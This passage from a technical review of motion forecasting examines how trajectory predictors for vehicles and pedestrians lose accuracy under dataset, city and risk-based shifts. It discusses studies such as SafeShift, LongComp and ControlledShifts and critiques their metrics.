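2. Two further networks provide the training signal. One reconstructs the observed past from the vectors and the other forecasts the future. The encoder learns to keep whatever both of them need, and the team then discards the two networks.
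3. The average of a scene's agent vectors gives the scene's position, and the average over scenes gives the dataset's centre, μ. A covariance matrix, Σ, describes the spread. It adds the variation between scenes to the average variation among agents within a scene.
4. The centre and spread define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud in 32 dimensions, which stands for the whole dataset.

To compare two clouds, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, D(P‖Q) is the average of ln(p/q) over points drawn from P. It is large when P often produces points that Q makes very unlikely. In one dimension, for Gaussians with centres μ and standard deviations σ,

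D(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + [σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2σ_Q²) − ½

The value of D depends on the order of the two distributions. If dataset A has a spread of 1 and dataset B a spread of 5, with the same centre, then D(A‖B) is about 1.1 and D(B‖A) is about 10.4. B covers everything in A, but most of B's scenes lie outside A's usual range. A model trained on B should therefore do better on A than a model trained on A does on B. To forecast how well a model will transfer, one puts the test dataset first and the training dataset second, and a low value suggests a low error.

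Across the 552 pairs, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the transfer error (95% confidence interval 0.782 to 0.840), where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely. The ratio of mean speeds alone had a correlation of 0.624. Three distances calculated from the same embedding, each the same in both directions, had correlations of only 0.41 to 0.48, which suggests that direction matters.

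Westny and colleagues also tried using the divergence to choose training data. For 20 of the 24 test datasets, the training dataset with the lowest divergence was among the three best. Choosing by divergence gave an error that was on average 0.10 m above that of the best choice. The gap was 0.34 m when choosing the dataset with the closest mean speed and 0.98 m when always choosing the largest dataset.

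The correlation may be less informative about two similar cities than about these 24 datasets as a group, because much of the variation probably comes from the obvious contrasts between motorways, city streets and footpaths. Each dataset also appears in 46 of the 552 pairs, so the pairs contain much less information than 552 independent experiments would.

The coverage scores given earlier, 358 for Waymo's coverage of nuScenes and 36,602 for the reverse, are values of this divergence. Their direction agrees with the losses that Feng and colleagues measured, but the ratio of about 100 does not mean that transfer is a hundred times worse one way. A different setting for stabilising the covariance matrices multiplied the median divergence by 875 but changed the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.817. The team also trained a second embedding that excluded Waymo and two other datasets. With that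 embedding, the two values were 134 and 968, a ratio of about 7.

The main embedding was trained on all 24 datasets, including the recorded futures in each. This isn't strictly necessary, since the second embedding still placed Waymo's dataset near Argoverse 1. But someone must record scenes in a new place before the encoder can locate them. A company could use the method to help choose training data for a city where it has begun recording, but not to anticipate problems in a city that none of its cars has visited.

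Pedestrian datasets differ greatly from most of the others. The partial exceptions are uniD, drone footage from a German university, and View-of-Delft, recorded from a car in the Netherlands, which both contain many pedestrians. Westny and colleagues conclude that direct transfer has little potential here, but their error matrix shows that models trained on several vehicle datasets, even motorway ones, did surprisingly well on the pedestrian data.

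Part of the explanation may be that the distance between two datasets depends on which one is used for training. In the second embedding, the divergence was about 40 with nuScenes as the training set and part of ETH/UCY as the test set, but between 7,000 and 11,000 with the roles reversed. This may be because a city driving dataset includes some pedestrians, while footpath recordings include no cars. The score may also contribute, because someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers only 4 m in three seconds, so one of six spread-out guesses will usually end close by. The team warns that such scores overrate forecasts of slow movement.

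### Scooter traffic in Taiwan

Most large driving datasets contain orderly traffic dominated by cars. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed 17.5 hours of traffic by drone at six sites in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars and riders weave between lanes. Pedestrians and riders of two- and three-wheelers make up 70% of the 65,400 tracks, compared with about 12% in Waymo's data. The team trained MTR on four datasets and tested it on each. One of the four, SinD, is drone footage of signalled junctions in China. The table gives BrierFDE.

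| Trained on | Tested on HetroD | Tested on SinD | Tested on Waymo | Tested on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HetroD | 0.44 | 3.71 | 26.49 | 21.39 |
| SinD | 3.30 | 2.06 | 26.34 | 16.07 |
| Waymo (30% of its data) | 6.71 | 4.26 | 2.28 | 4.01 |
| nuScenes | 6.76 | 5.14 | 10.43 | 2.95 |

The Waymo-trained model's transfer loss on HetroD was 6.27, more than its reported gap of 4.43, because a model trained on HetroD has low errors on HetroD's test scenarios. The Waymo-trained model did worst on two-wheelers. On a filtered set of test cases, its error was 8.69 for scooters and motorcycles, 3.64 for cars and other vehicles, and 2.85 for pedestrians. Training on HetroD reduced these errors to 1.16, 0.83 and 0.26.

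MTR's error of 0.44 comes from a random split in which the training and test scenarios share the same six sites. When Chen and colleagues trained on some of the sites and tested on others, MTR's error rose to 1.17 (an increase of 166%) and Wayformer's rose from 0.75 to 1.53 (104%). Both errors more than doubled with a change of site, even though the drone, the labels and the country stayed the same. The new sites may also have been harder to predict, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no model trained on them.

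Forecast error changed little when models trained on traffic between 7 and 9 a.m. were tested on traffic between 11 a.m. and noon. MTR's error fell by 5% and Wayformer's rose by 1%. The test covered only the change from rush hour to late morning at familiar sites, and did not include night, rain or another season.

The two drone datasets transferred better to each other than the car-recorded datasets transferred to either. Chen and colleagues attribute this to viewpoint, because a drone sees every road user all the time, while a car loses track of people who pass behind other vehicles. A large gap remained even when they gave MTR goal points calculated from the test dataset, so unsuitable goal points cannot explain the gap. The mix of traffic still could, since SinD, like HetroD, has many riders and pedestrians (62%). In the embedding of 24 datasets, several drone datasets, including SinD,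 lie close to nuScenes and Waymo's data, which also counts against viewpoint as the main cause.

### Pedestrians and the constant-velocity rule

Researchers in pedestrian prediction have long used a small version of this kind of test. They train a model on four parts of ETH/UCY and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The model receives 3.2 seconds of motion and forecasts the next 4.8. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) uses this leave-one-out procedure as its out-of-distribution test.

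*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) used the five scenes of the ETH and UCY pedestrian datasets to compare learned models with a rule that needs no training. The rule assumes that each person keeps the speed and direction of their latest step. Its average error over the five scenes was 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 m for RED and 0.45 m for SR-LSTM, the two leading networks of the time that output a single path. A plain recurrent network had an average error of 0.99 m.

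Nearly all of the rule's lead over RED came from one part, Hotel, where the rule's error was 0.27 m and RED's was 0.47 m. On the other four parts, their errors differed by at most 0.02 m. Most people at Hotel walk up or down in the dataset's coordinates, while most people in the other parts walk left or right. A network given absolute positions learned the usual direction of travel from the other parts and wrongly predicted it at Hotel too.

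The team confirmed this by changing the inputs. A simple network given absolute positions had an error of 1.59 m at Hotel. Replacing these with steps relative to the previous position cut the error to 0.45 m, and randomly rotating the training paths cut it further, to 0.30 m. Most of the error here therefore came from how the network represented space, and the people at Hotel were no harder to predict than anyone else.

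After this repair, a network given only the latest step still did as well as one given the full history. Adding the recent tracks of the 12 nearest people raised the average error from 0.42 m to 0.47 m. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions either are too complex to predict or have little effect on most paths. However, close encounters are rare and so have little effect on an average over all walkers, even though they matter most to a robot moving through a crowd.

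The rule is no longer as accurate as the best networks on these five scenes. In *TrajEvo*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) scored each method on the best of its 20 predicted paths. A version of the rule that varies the direction at random had an average error of 0.47 m, more than twice that of the networks MoFlow (0.20 m) and EigenTrajectory (0.21 m).

Zhao and colleagues had a language model write and repeatedly revise short prediction programs, starting from the constant-velocity rule. On ETH/UCY, the programs were less accurate than the newest networks (0.36 m). Under the larger shift to the Stanford Drone Dataset, which none of the methods had trained on, they beat every network tested, including MoFlow. *Learning Velocity and Acceleration* (2025) notes that ETH/UCY gives positions in metres and the Stanford data gives them in pixels. This difference may have contributed to the result.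 Extending someone's last step works equally well in either unit, but a network has learned typical step lengths, so an imperfect conversion would reduce its accuracy more.

The newer networks' advantage also depends on best-of-20 scoring, and some recent models that predict a single path are no more accurate than the constant-velocity rule. In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of the learned models has an average error of 0.58 m, compared with 0.39 m for the rule in the 2019 comparison and 0.52 m in the 2025 one. The model's weakest result relative to the rule is again at Hotel. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) reports that a general model of motion, never trained for prediction, matches an early network called Social-LSTM on pedestrian data, but the constant-velocity rule is also more accurate than Social-LSTM.

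Robot builders still use the constant-velocity rule. For example, the planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) predicts that people will keep moving in a straight line at their current speed.

In data recorded from cars, models lose less accuracy on pedestrians than on vehicles when tested on a different dataset. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on pedestrians from Argoverse 2 and tested it on those from Waymo. Its error was 25% higher than that of a model trained on Waymo's pedestrians. For vehicles, the same change of dataset raised the error by 79%.

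### What changes along with the place

When a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, the streets and people are new, but so are the cameras, the software and the choices about what data to include. Any of these changes can raise the error, even if people behave exactly as they did in the training data.

The effect of tracking noise on a forecast depends on the sampling rate. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) follows the usual practice of sampling ETH/UCY every 0.4 seconds. If each recorded position is off by about 5 cm along one axis, a speed estimated from the last two positions at that spacing is wrong by about 0.18 m/s, which shifts a 4.8-second forecast by 0.85 m. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, the same noise shifts the forecast by 3.4 m. A learned predictor can smooth its input, but how much smoothing it learns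 depends on the noise in its training data.

The datasets also space their map points differently, in addition to the differences in history length and map labels mentioned earlier. Waymo includes each vehicle's size, while nuScenes and Argoverse 2 do not. Feng and colleagues resampled the maps, dropped the vehicle sizes and cut all histories to the same length. This makes the inputs comparable, but each model then performs a somewhat different task from the one its dataset was built for.

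Object classes can also differ between datasets. Waymo's benchmark scores vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a scooter from Taiwan has to be labeled as one of these. Some of the large error on two-wheelers could come from that labeling rather than from how people ride.

Dataset builders also choose which agents a model must predict. For HetroD, Chen and colleagues picked road users who travelled long distances, turned sharply or moved through dense traffic. Two teams could therefore film the same junction and publish test sets of quite different difficulty, one with mostly turning scooters and the other with mostly cars driving straight.

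The same recordings can give different results when they are processed differently. The single-path constant-velocity rule has nothing to train, yet its average error on ETH/UCY was 0.39 m for Schöller and colleagues and 0.52 m for Zhao and colleagues. On the ETH part of the dataset, the errors were 0.58 m and 1.01 m. The 0.13 m difference between the averages is larger than the rule's lead over the best single-path networks in 2019, so errors from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking models.

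The best way to limit these confounds is to change the city within one dataset. The Shifts dataset does this with unseen cities and weather. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 scenarios from each of three cities in nuPlan, a large dataset for planning research. The table gives AutoBot's BrierFDE.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
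| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every move to another city caused a transfer loss of 0.5 to 2.5, so differences between datasets cannot explain all of the losses measured elsewhere. The Singapore-trained model did worst on average, which the team attributes to driving on the left. Yet the Boston-trained model lost more in Pittsburgh (1.7), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (1.3). Each city had only 10,000 scenarios, so some of these losses would probably shrink with more training data, as AutoBot's loss from Waymo to nuScenes did.

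## Tests that hold out the rare or dangerous part of one dataset

Researchers can also create a shift within a single dataset by re-splitting it. They score every scenario on one property, such as how close its road users came to colliding, then train a predictor on the ordinary scenarios and test it on the extreme ones. The cameras, tracking software, map format and forecast length stay the same, so they cannot cause a rise in error as they can when a model moves between datasets. The test also concentrates on events that are too rare in a random sample to affect the average error.

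### How a re-split works

ControlledShifts, by Navarro and colleagues, re-splits a dataset using two functions. The characterisation function c turns each scenario s into a description e = c(s), which may be one number or many. The splitting function f compares e with the descriptions of all the other scenarios and assigns s to the seen portion, for training and validation, or to the unseen portion, for testing. For example, c could count the pedestrians in a scenario, and f could hold out the 15% of scenarios with the most pedestrians. The reported gap compares a model's performance on the unseen portion with its performance on the seen scenarios kept back for validation.

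A simple version of this test sorts scenarios by manoeuvre. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) removed left turns, right turns or unusually fast tracks from the Argoverse 1 training data and used them as the shifted test cases.

The kind of shift depends on whether c uses the future part of the recording. Suppose 100 cars approach a junction in exactly the same way and ten of them then brake hard. If c measures braking over the whole recording, those ten go into the test portion, and a model trained on the other 90 learns that such an approach never ends in hard braking. The split produces a conditional shift even though all the drivers come from one city. If c uses only the approach, all 100 cars go into the same portion, and the split produces a covariate shift.

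The held-out scenarios are usually harder for any model, so measuring transfer loss requires a second model trained on some of the extreme scenarios and tested on others. None of the three main re-splitting studies reports this comparison, but two also include models trained on random splits of the same data, which allows a rough check.

### Holding out the riskiest fifth

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, scored about 170,000 Waymo scenarios by risk. The score builds up in four steps:

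1. Each road user gets a set of individual measures. These include speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), waiting time, deviation from the speed limit and how unusual the path is.
2. Each pair of road users gets a set of shared measures. Time-to-collision is how long the two would take to meet if neither changed speed. Others are the time gap between a follower and a leader, the braking needed to avoid a crash, and the difference between the times at which the two reach a point where their paths cross.
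3. Where a small value means danger, as with time-to-collision, the team inverts it. They take the worst value of each measure over the recording and add the measures up with fixed weights. A road user's score is its individual total plus the totals for all its pairs.
4. The scene's score adds up those of its road users, with more weight for those close to an agent that the benchmark asks models to predict. The team then adjusts the total for the number of road users present.

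A score based only on what happened would miss danger that a careful driver averted. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 40 m from a stationary queue, and its driver brakes gently to stop 5 m short. Time-to-collision never falls below about 2.6 seconds, so the scene looks calm. If the driver had been looking at a phone, the car would have hit the queue after four seconds.

Stoler and colleagues therefore score each road user a second time, replacing its recorded future with one in which it continues along its lane at constant speed while everyone else moves as recorded. They keep the higher of the two scores for each road user and use the 20% of scenes with the highest total scores as the test set.

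The team trained MTR and A-VRNN, a recurrent network that pools information about neighbours. For comparison, they also split the data at random and by the clusters that Ye and colleagues had used. Their collision rate is the average number of other road users that a predicted path hits, which differs slightly from the share of cases with a collision. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the validation result first, then the test result.

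| Split | Paths scored | minADE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Recorded tracks | – | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Random | MTR | 0.73 → 0.73 m | 0.062 → 0.061 |
| Clusters | MTR | 0.69 → 0.71 m | 0.060 → 0.051 |
| Risk | Recorded tracks | – | 0.005 → 0.017 |
| Risk | MTR | 0.72 → 0.74 m | 0.044 → 0.100 |
| Risk | A-VRNN | 1.99 → 2.13 m | 0.042 → 0.099 |

MTR's closest predicted path was almost as accurate in the risky scenes as in the ordinary ones, with a minFDE of 1.59 m in both, but its collision rate more than doubled. Judged by distance errors alone, this shift would have seemed almost harmless. Under the cluster split, by contrast, distance errors rose slightly and the collision rate fell.

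Some of the extra collisions would occur even with perfect forecasts. The recorded tracks have a collision rate of 0.005 in the ordinary scenes and 0.017 in the risky ones, probably because the metric counts very close passes and tracking errors as collisions. Subtracting these rates from the forecasts' rates leaves 0.039 and 0.083, so the forecasts account for 0.044 of the 0.056 rise.

Even the 0.044 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasts were worse than those of a model trained on risky scenes. The ordinary and risky portions make up the whole dataset, so MTR's approximate rate on an average scene is its two rates weighted by the size of the portions, or 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.055. The MTR trained on a random split, whose training data included plenty of risky scenes, had a rate of 0.061 to 0.062. If leaving risky scenes out of training had made the forecasts collide more often,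 0.055 should have been the higher rate.

The calculation is rough because the published rates average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, whose shares may differ between the portions. For the recorded tracks, which training cannot affect, it gives 0.0074, compared with 0.008 to 0.009 in the random split, so it seems to run slightly low. It could therefore miss a small transfer loss, but most of the doubling appears to come from harder scenes. A-VRNN's collision rates follow the same pattern (0.053 against 0.057 to 0.058), but its weighted minADE is 2.02 m, worse than the 1.80 to 1.82 m of the version trained on the random split, which could reflect a transfer loss in distance error.

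Without the second scoring, when the team chose the risky scenes from the recorded tracks alone, MTR's collision rate still rose by 115%, compared with 127% for the full method. The simpler selection produced the larger rise in distance error (minFDE), from 1.57 to 1.64 m.

### What SafeShift's repair cost

Stoler and colleagues then tried to reduce the collisions without adding any risky scenes to the training data. They gave road users with high risk scores more weight in training and supplied the constant-speed risk score, which can be computed from the observed history alone, as an extra input. They also added a training objective that rewards confidence in the predicted path that runs into the fewest others.

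In the risky scenes, MTR's collision rate fell 14%, from 0.100 to 0.086, but its minADE rose from 0.74 to 0.89 m and its minFDE from 1.59 to 1.91 m. According to the team, these errors rose because the new objective competes with MTR's existing one, which favours the path closest to the recording. A-VRNN has no objective that favours the closest path. Its collision rate fell by only 6%, but its minADE improved from 2.13 to 1.91 m.

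For MTR, most of the improvement came from the collision objective, which on its own lowered the predicted collision rate in risky scenes to 0.093. The risk scores on their own raised it to 0.103. The full repair also cut MTR's rate in ordinary scenes by 16%, from 0.044 to 0.037. The rate in risky scenes was still about 2.3 times as high, so the repair reduced predicted collisions in both kinds of scene without changing the relative effect of the shift.

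### Equal accuracy, more collisions

The spacing between people helps explain how collisions can rise while distance errors stay the same. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, studied the ETH/UCY recordings and laboratory experiments in which two streams of walkers met in a corridor. Average density ranged from 0.13 to 3 people per square metre. Evenly spaced people would be about 2.8 m apart at the lowest density and 0.6 m apart at the highest. A forecast error of 0.4 m is harmless when people are 2.8 m apart, but at 0.6 m it can make their predicted positions overlap.

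Korbmacher and colleagues compared two recurrent networks with two rule-based models, one that treats people as particles that repel each other and one that picks velocities that avoid a collision. The networks had lower distance errors at every crowd density, but their forecasts contained many more collisions than the recorded paths or the rule-based forecasts, especially in dense crowds. The rule-based models have collision avoidance built in, whereas the networks were trained only to reduce distance error. The test data came from the same collections as the training data, so lower distance error can come with more collisions even without a deliberate shift.

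Best-of-many scoring adds to the problem by judging each person separately. Suppose a predictor outputs two futures for a pair of friends walking together. In the first, its average error is 0.1 m for one friend and 1.5 m for the other. In the second, the errors are 1.3 m and 0.1 m. The usual minADE takes the better future for each friend and reports 0.1 m, although neither future is accurate for both. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing a single future for everyone, which gives 0.7 m here.

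When they added this joint error to the training of AgentFormer, an existing pedestrian predictor, the joint error on ETH/UCY was 7% lower than that of the best earlier method and the collision rate was 16% lower. Collisions can therefore be reduced without losing accuracy. *A Layered Foundation for Reliable Trajectory Forecasting* similarly reports 6% to 12% fewer collisions between people, with no loss of accuracy, for a network that also uses body pose and a detailed view of the surroundings.

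Prediction collision rate has weaknesses too. It does not penalize a forecast that wrongly sends a car across an empty field, because the car hits nothing. A cautious, plausible forecast can also raise the rate, because the metric compares each forecast with what other people did in the recording. If the recorded car drove on and another followed close behind, a forecast in which the first car brakes will count as a collision, although the second driver would have braked too. The collision rate is most informative alongside distance errors, with the rate for the recorded tracks as a baseline.

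### New combinations of familiar situations

A single risk score can be high for many reasons, so a poor result does not show what made prediction difficult. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) instead describes each road user by two contexts. The ego context covers the road user's own motion, its lane, and nearby signs and crossings. "Ego" here means the road user whose path the model predicts, which need not be the self-driving car. The social context covers which other road users are nearby, how fast they are approaching, and where their paths would cross the ego's. For example, a car slowing for a stop sign might be one ego context, and a cyclist approaching from the right one social context.

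The team computed both descriptions from the observed history alone, for about 500,000 agents in Waymo's data. Small networks compressed each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts for each type of road user. To find the hard contexts, the team measured the average distance in each one between the endpoint of a Kalman filter's extrapolation and the recorded position.

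They then built two tests. In the open-world test, they held out every agent in the hardest contexts, so each test case contains at least one context absent from the training data. In the closed-world test, they returned half of each held-out context's pairings to the training data. The training data may then include cars slowing for stop signs and cyclists approaching from the right, but never both at once.

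The predictor was an MTR reduced to 2.5 million parameters. Stoler and colleagues averaged its errors across difficulty classes so that easy cases did not dominate, which is one reason the values in the table look high. Each cell gives the error in familiar combinations, then in new ones. The two distance scores are in metres.

| Test and predictor | minADE | minFDE | BrierFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
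| Closed-world, MTR | 2.11 → 2.11 | 4.63 → 4.99 | 5.12 → 5.47 |
| Closed-world, MTR with repair | 2.05 → 2.11 | 4.41 → 4.84 | 4.89 → 5.32 |
| Open-world, MTR | 1.97 → 2.12 | 4.33 → 5.15 | 4.82 → 5.65 |
| Open-world, MTR with repair | 1.94 → 2.06 | 4.28 → 5.01 | 4.77 → 5.49 |

Averaged over the three scores, MTR's error rose by 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. The held-out cases were about 20% harder than the validation cases in both tests by the Kalman measure, so the larger rise in the open-world test probably reflects unfamiliar contexts more than difficulty of that kind. This is better evidence of transfer loss than SafeShift's, although cases that are equally hard to extrapolate can still differ in how hard they are for a network.

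The split also creates a milder shift than a move to a new place would, because the team assigned individual road users, not whole scenarios, to training or testing. A test car may drive through a junction that appears in the training data, at the same moment and with the same road users around it.

The repair adds a set of small network modules and another network that combines them according to each case's contexts. It also trains the predictor to estimate how difficult each case will be. Stoler and colleagues report that this reduces the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but those figures compare the repaired model's error in new combinations with the original model's error in familiar ones. Measured against the repaired model's own error in familiar combinations, the average gap is about 7% in the closed-world test and about 13% in the open-world test. The repair lowered minFDE in new combinations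 by about 3% in both tests, but in the closed-world test it lowered error in familiar combinations even more, so the gap there widened. LongComp reports no collision rates, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts also became safer.

### Three tails of the same data

SafeShift and LongComp use different splits, scores and versions of MTR, so nobody can rank models across the two. ControlledShifts applies one procedure to three properties of the same set of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. Each resulting benchmark uses about 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

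The characterisation function for **BackgroundAgents** counts bystanders, the road users that human annotators in the CausalAgents project had judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle's behaviour. The test set is the 15% of scenarios with the most bystanders, and Navarro and colleagues delete the bystanders before testing. Their removal should not affect a model that had learned to ignore them.

**EgoSafeShift** adapts SafeShift's risk score to the ego vehicle's point of view and holds out the highest-scoring 15%. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software for this kind of scoring. The software gives more weight to road users near the ego vehicle and to encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Unlike SafeShift, it caps each measure at a threshold. The team resets these thresholds for each dataset, so the same score can mean different levels of danger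 in different datasets.

The **Environments** test holds out certain types of road layout. The software turns each map into a graph of connected points and summarises it by how heat would spread along the connections, which differs between a dense grid and a single long road. A clustering algorithm sorts these summaries into ten groups, and the groups that are most uniform internally and most clearly separated from the rest become the test set.

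The unseen sets of BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share only 1% of their combined scenarios, while two random sets of that size would share about 8%. This may be partly because the risk score averages over road users. One dangerous encounter among ten road users raises that average far more than the same encounter among a hundred, so crowded scenes can rank as safe.

Navarro and colleagues trained four established predictors: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a version of MTR reduced to 27.2 million. The reference, Naive, is the small network that receives only the ego vehicle's track. The table shows how each model's minFDE and collision rate changed from seen to unseen scenarios.

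| Model | BackgroundAgents: minFDE / collisions | EgoSafeShift: minFDE / collisions | Environments: minFDE / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +12% / −12% | +3% / +8% | −5% / −7% |
| AutoBot | +27% / +12% | +21% / +45% | +37% / −2% |
| SceneTransformer | +23% / −34% | +8% / +21% | +17% / −9% |
| Wayformer | +21% / −37% | +11% / +27% | +8% / 0% |
| MTR | +21% / −39% | +11% / +28% | +8% / −8% |

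EgoSafeShift had the smallest average effect on minFDE but was the only benchmark on which every model's collision rate rose. On BackgroundAgents, distance errors rose sharply while most collision rates fell, partly because deleting the bystanders leaves fewer people to run into. A ranking of the three shifts by harm would depend on the metric.

### A quality score that hides collisions

Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores per model. The first, quality, compares the model with Naive. For each metric, they divide Naive's error by the model's, so that a ratio above 1 means the model did better. They do this once for seen scenarios and once for unseen ones, and take the geometric mean of the two ratios:

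quality = average over five metrics of √(ratio on seen × ratio on unseen)

The table works this out for Wayformer on EgoSafeShift.

| Metric | Naive, seen → unseen | Wayformer, seen → unseen | Ratios, seen and unseen | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrierFDE | 11.480 → 11.810 | 2.592 → 2.847 | 4.43, 4.15 | 4.29 |
| minFDE | 10.961 → 11.294 | 2.113 → 2.356 | 5.19, 4.79 | 4.99 |
| minADE | 3.672 → 3.965 | 0.828 → 0.904 | 4.43, 4.39 | 4.41 |
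| Miss rate | 0.643 → 0.687 | 0.374 → 0.378 | 1.72, 1.82 | 1.77 |
| Collision rate | 0.049 → 0.053 | 0.052 → 0.066 | 0.94, 0.80 | 0.87 |

The five means average 3.26, the highest quality score in the study. But Wayformer's collision ratio is 0.87 because its forecasts collided with other road users more often than Naive's, as they did on the random split. MTR (0.82) and SceneTransformer (0.72) did worse. Navarro and colleagues point out that these three models fall below Naive on collisions, but the combined score does not show this.

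Collisions hardly affect the quality score. If all of Wayformer's forecasts had ended in a collision, its score would have fallen only to 3.10, still far ahead of second-placed MTR's 2.36. Three of the five metrics measure distance, and one of those, BrierFDE, includes another, minFDE. Distance ratios of four or five therefore outweigh any effect of the collision ratio.

Naive's closest path typically ends about 11 m from the truth, so its low collision rate is not evidence that it forecasts safely. Many of its paths may miss other road users simply because they lead to places where nobody is. AutoBot is a more interesting exception, with a collision rate of 0.032 on the unseen scenarios, less than half of Wayformer's. It also had the largest relative increase (45%), so a ranking by percentage change would put the model with the fewest collisions last. AutoBot's results call for caution,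 however, because its minADE on seen scenarios (2.91 m) is larger than its minFDE (2.76 m). Errors normally grow with time, and the other networks' minADE is less than half their minFDE. Either AutoBot's paths go astray midway or the scoring contains an error.

### A stability score with a moving reference

The second score, stability, uses the same formula but compares each model with itself. It divides the model's error when trained and tested on a random split by its error on the benchmark. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the model did as well under the shift as without one.

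Wayformer's stability on EgoSafeShift is 1.03, although its minFDE rose by 11% and its collision rate by 27% from the seen portion to the unseen portion. This happens because the two sides of each ratio use different scenes. Removing the riskiest 15% makes the seen portion easier than a random sample, so Wayformer's minFDE there was 2.11 m, compared with 2.31 m on the random split. This lower error cancels out the higher error on the unseen portion, so the easier scenes created by the split raise the model's score.

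Naive is the most stable model, with an average score of 1.03 over the three benchmarks, followed by MTR (0.99), SceneTransformer (0.97), Wayformer (0.95) and AutoBot (0.84). Naive ranks first because it scored 1.19 on Environments. On the other two benchmarks it scored 0.95, which would place it fourth.

### Whether the intended shift caused the gap

Naive's result on Environments shows that something besides the shift affected the errors. Its minFDE was 8.04 m on the seen portion and 7.68 m on the unseen portion. Together, the two portions contain the same scenarios as the random split, where its minFDE was between 10.6 and 10.7 m. Both Environments errors are lower than that, so the network trained for Environments was about 25% more accurate overall. Wayformer was less accurate on Environments, with errors of 2.72 and 2.93 m, compared with 2.31 to 2.33 m under the random split.

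Navarro and colleagues trained every model once per benchmark and attribute all the reported differences to the shifts. A single run cannot support that, because networks trained from different random starting points can differ in accuracy, and only repeated runs would show by how much. If this variation accounts for Naive's 25%, it could also account for many of the gaps in the results, which are mostly smaller.

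Another problem with BackgroundAgents is that its test scenarios differ from the training scenarios in two ways. They originally had far more bystanders, and the team then removed them. Naive receives no data on other agents, so removing them cannot change its forecasts, yet its minFDE rose by 12%, from 11.36 to 12.76 m. Scenes with many bystanders must therefore differ in some other way that makes the ego vehicle harder to predict, perhaps by having larger junctions or more stopping and starting. The established predictors got worse by 21% to 27%, presumably in part for the same reason. Testing each model on the same crowded scenes with and without the bystanders would isolate the effect of removing them.

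The Environments split tests the less worrying change, from complex city junctions to simpler roads. Groups of maps that are uniform and clearly separate from the rest tend to be simple, and the held-out layouts are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings. The trained models made larger errors on these layouts, while Naive's errors were slightly smaller, which suggests that unfamiliar layouts matter. But a company moving its cars from a suburb to an old city centre needs to test the change from simple roads to complex ones.

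Weighting the two portions of EgoSafeShift by size allows the same check as for SafeShift. Over the whole collection, Wayformer trained without the risky scenes had an average minFDE of 2.15 m, lower than the 2.31 to 2.33 m of the version trained on a random split. Its average collision rate was also lower, at 0.054 against 0.060 to 0.061. MTR and SceneTransformer also had a lower minFDE than their versions trained on a random split, but MTR's collision rate was slightly higher (0.057 against 0.054 to 0.056), and so was SceneTransformer's miss rate (0.51 against 0.49). AutoBot did worse on both minFDE (2.85 m against about 2.5 m) and collision rate (0.024 against 0.017). The results therefore show no consistent harm to the three larger models from leaving risky scenes out of training, though chance differences between training runs could account for changes of this size.

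Navarro and colleagues could settle much of this without new recordings. Each unseen set contains nearly 7,000 scenarios, and roughly 2,000 of them are absent from the random split's training data. Scoring both versions of every model on those 2,000 would measure the transfer loss directly, and a few repeated training runs would show how much of it is noise.

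## Experiments that alter one input at a time

Researchers can isolate the effect of one input by altering a recording, whereas the BackgroundAgents split could not isolate the effect of the bystanders. They change one thing in a scene, such as a neighbouring car, the map or the length of a track, and run the same trained predictor on both versions. Since nothing else differs, that change must have caused any difference between the two forecasts. A comparison between cities can't isolate one cause, because streets, drivers and sensors all change together.

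Altering one input may create a scene that never occurs. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian and a researcher deletes the pedestrian. The car now has no apparent reason to brake, and the recorded future, in which it stops, may no longer be the correct forecast. A changed forecast proves that the network uses the pedestrian's track, but an error in this scene doesn't show that the network would fail in real traffic.

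As with other shifts, measuring transfer loss requires a second model, in this case one trained on altered scenes. If that model also predicts poorly on altered scenes, the alteration probably removed information that any model would need.

### Deleting road users who don't matter

The CausalAgents benchmark tests whether forecasts depend on road users who should not affect them. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people watch 20-second segments of Waymo's validation data and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driving the ego vehicle. The researchers asked them to mark an agent if they were unsure. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as relevant if any one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of agents were relevant on average. Their average distance from the ego vehicle was 28 m, compared with 49 m for all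 agents.

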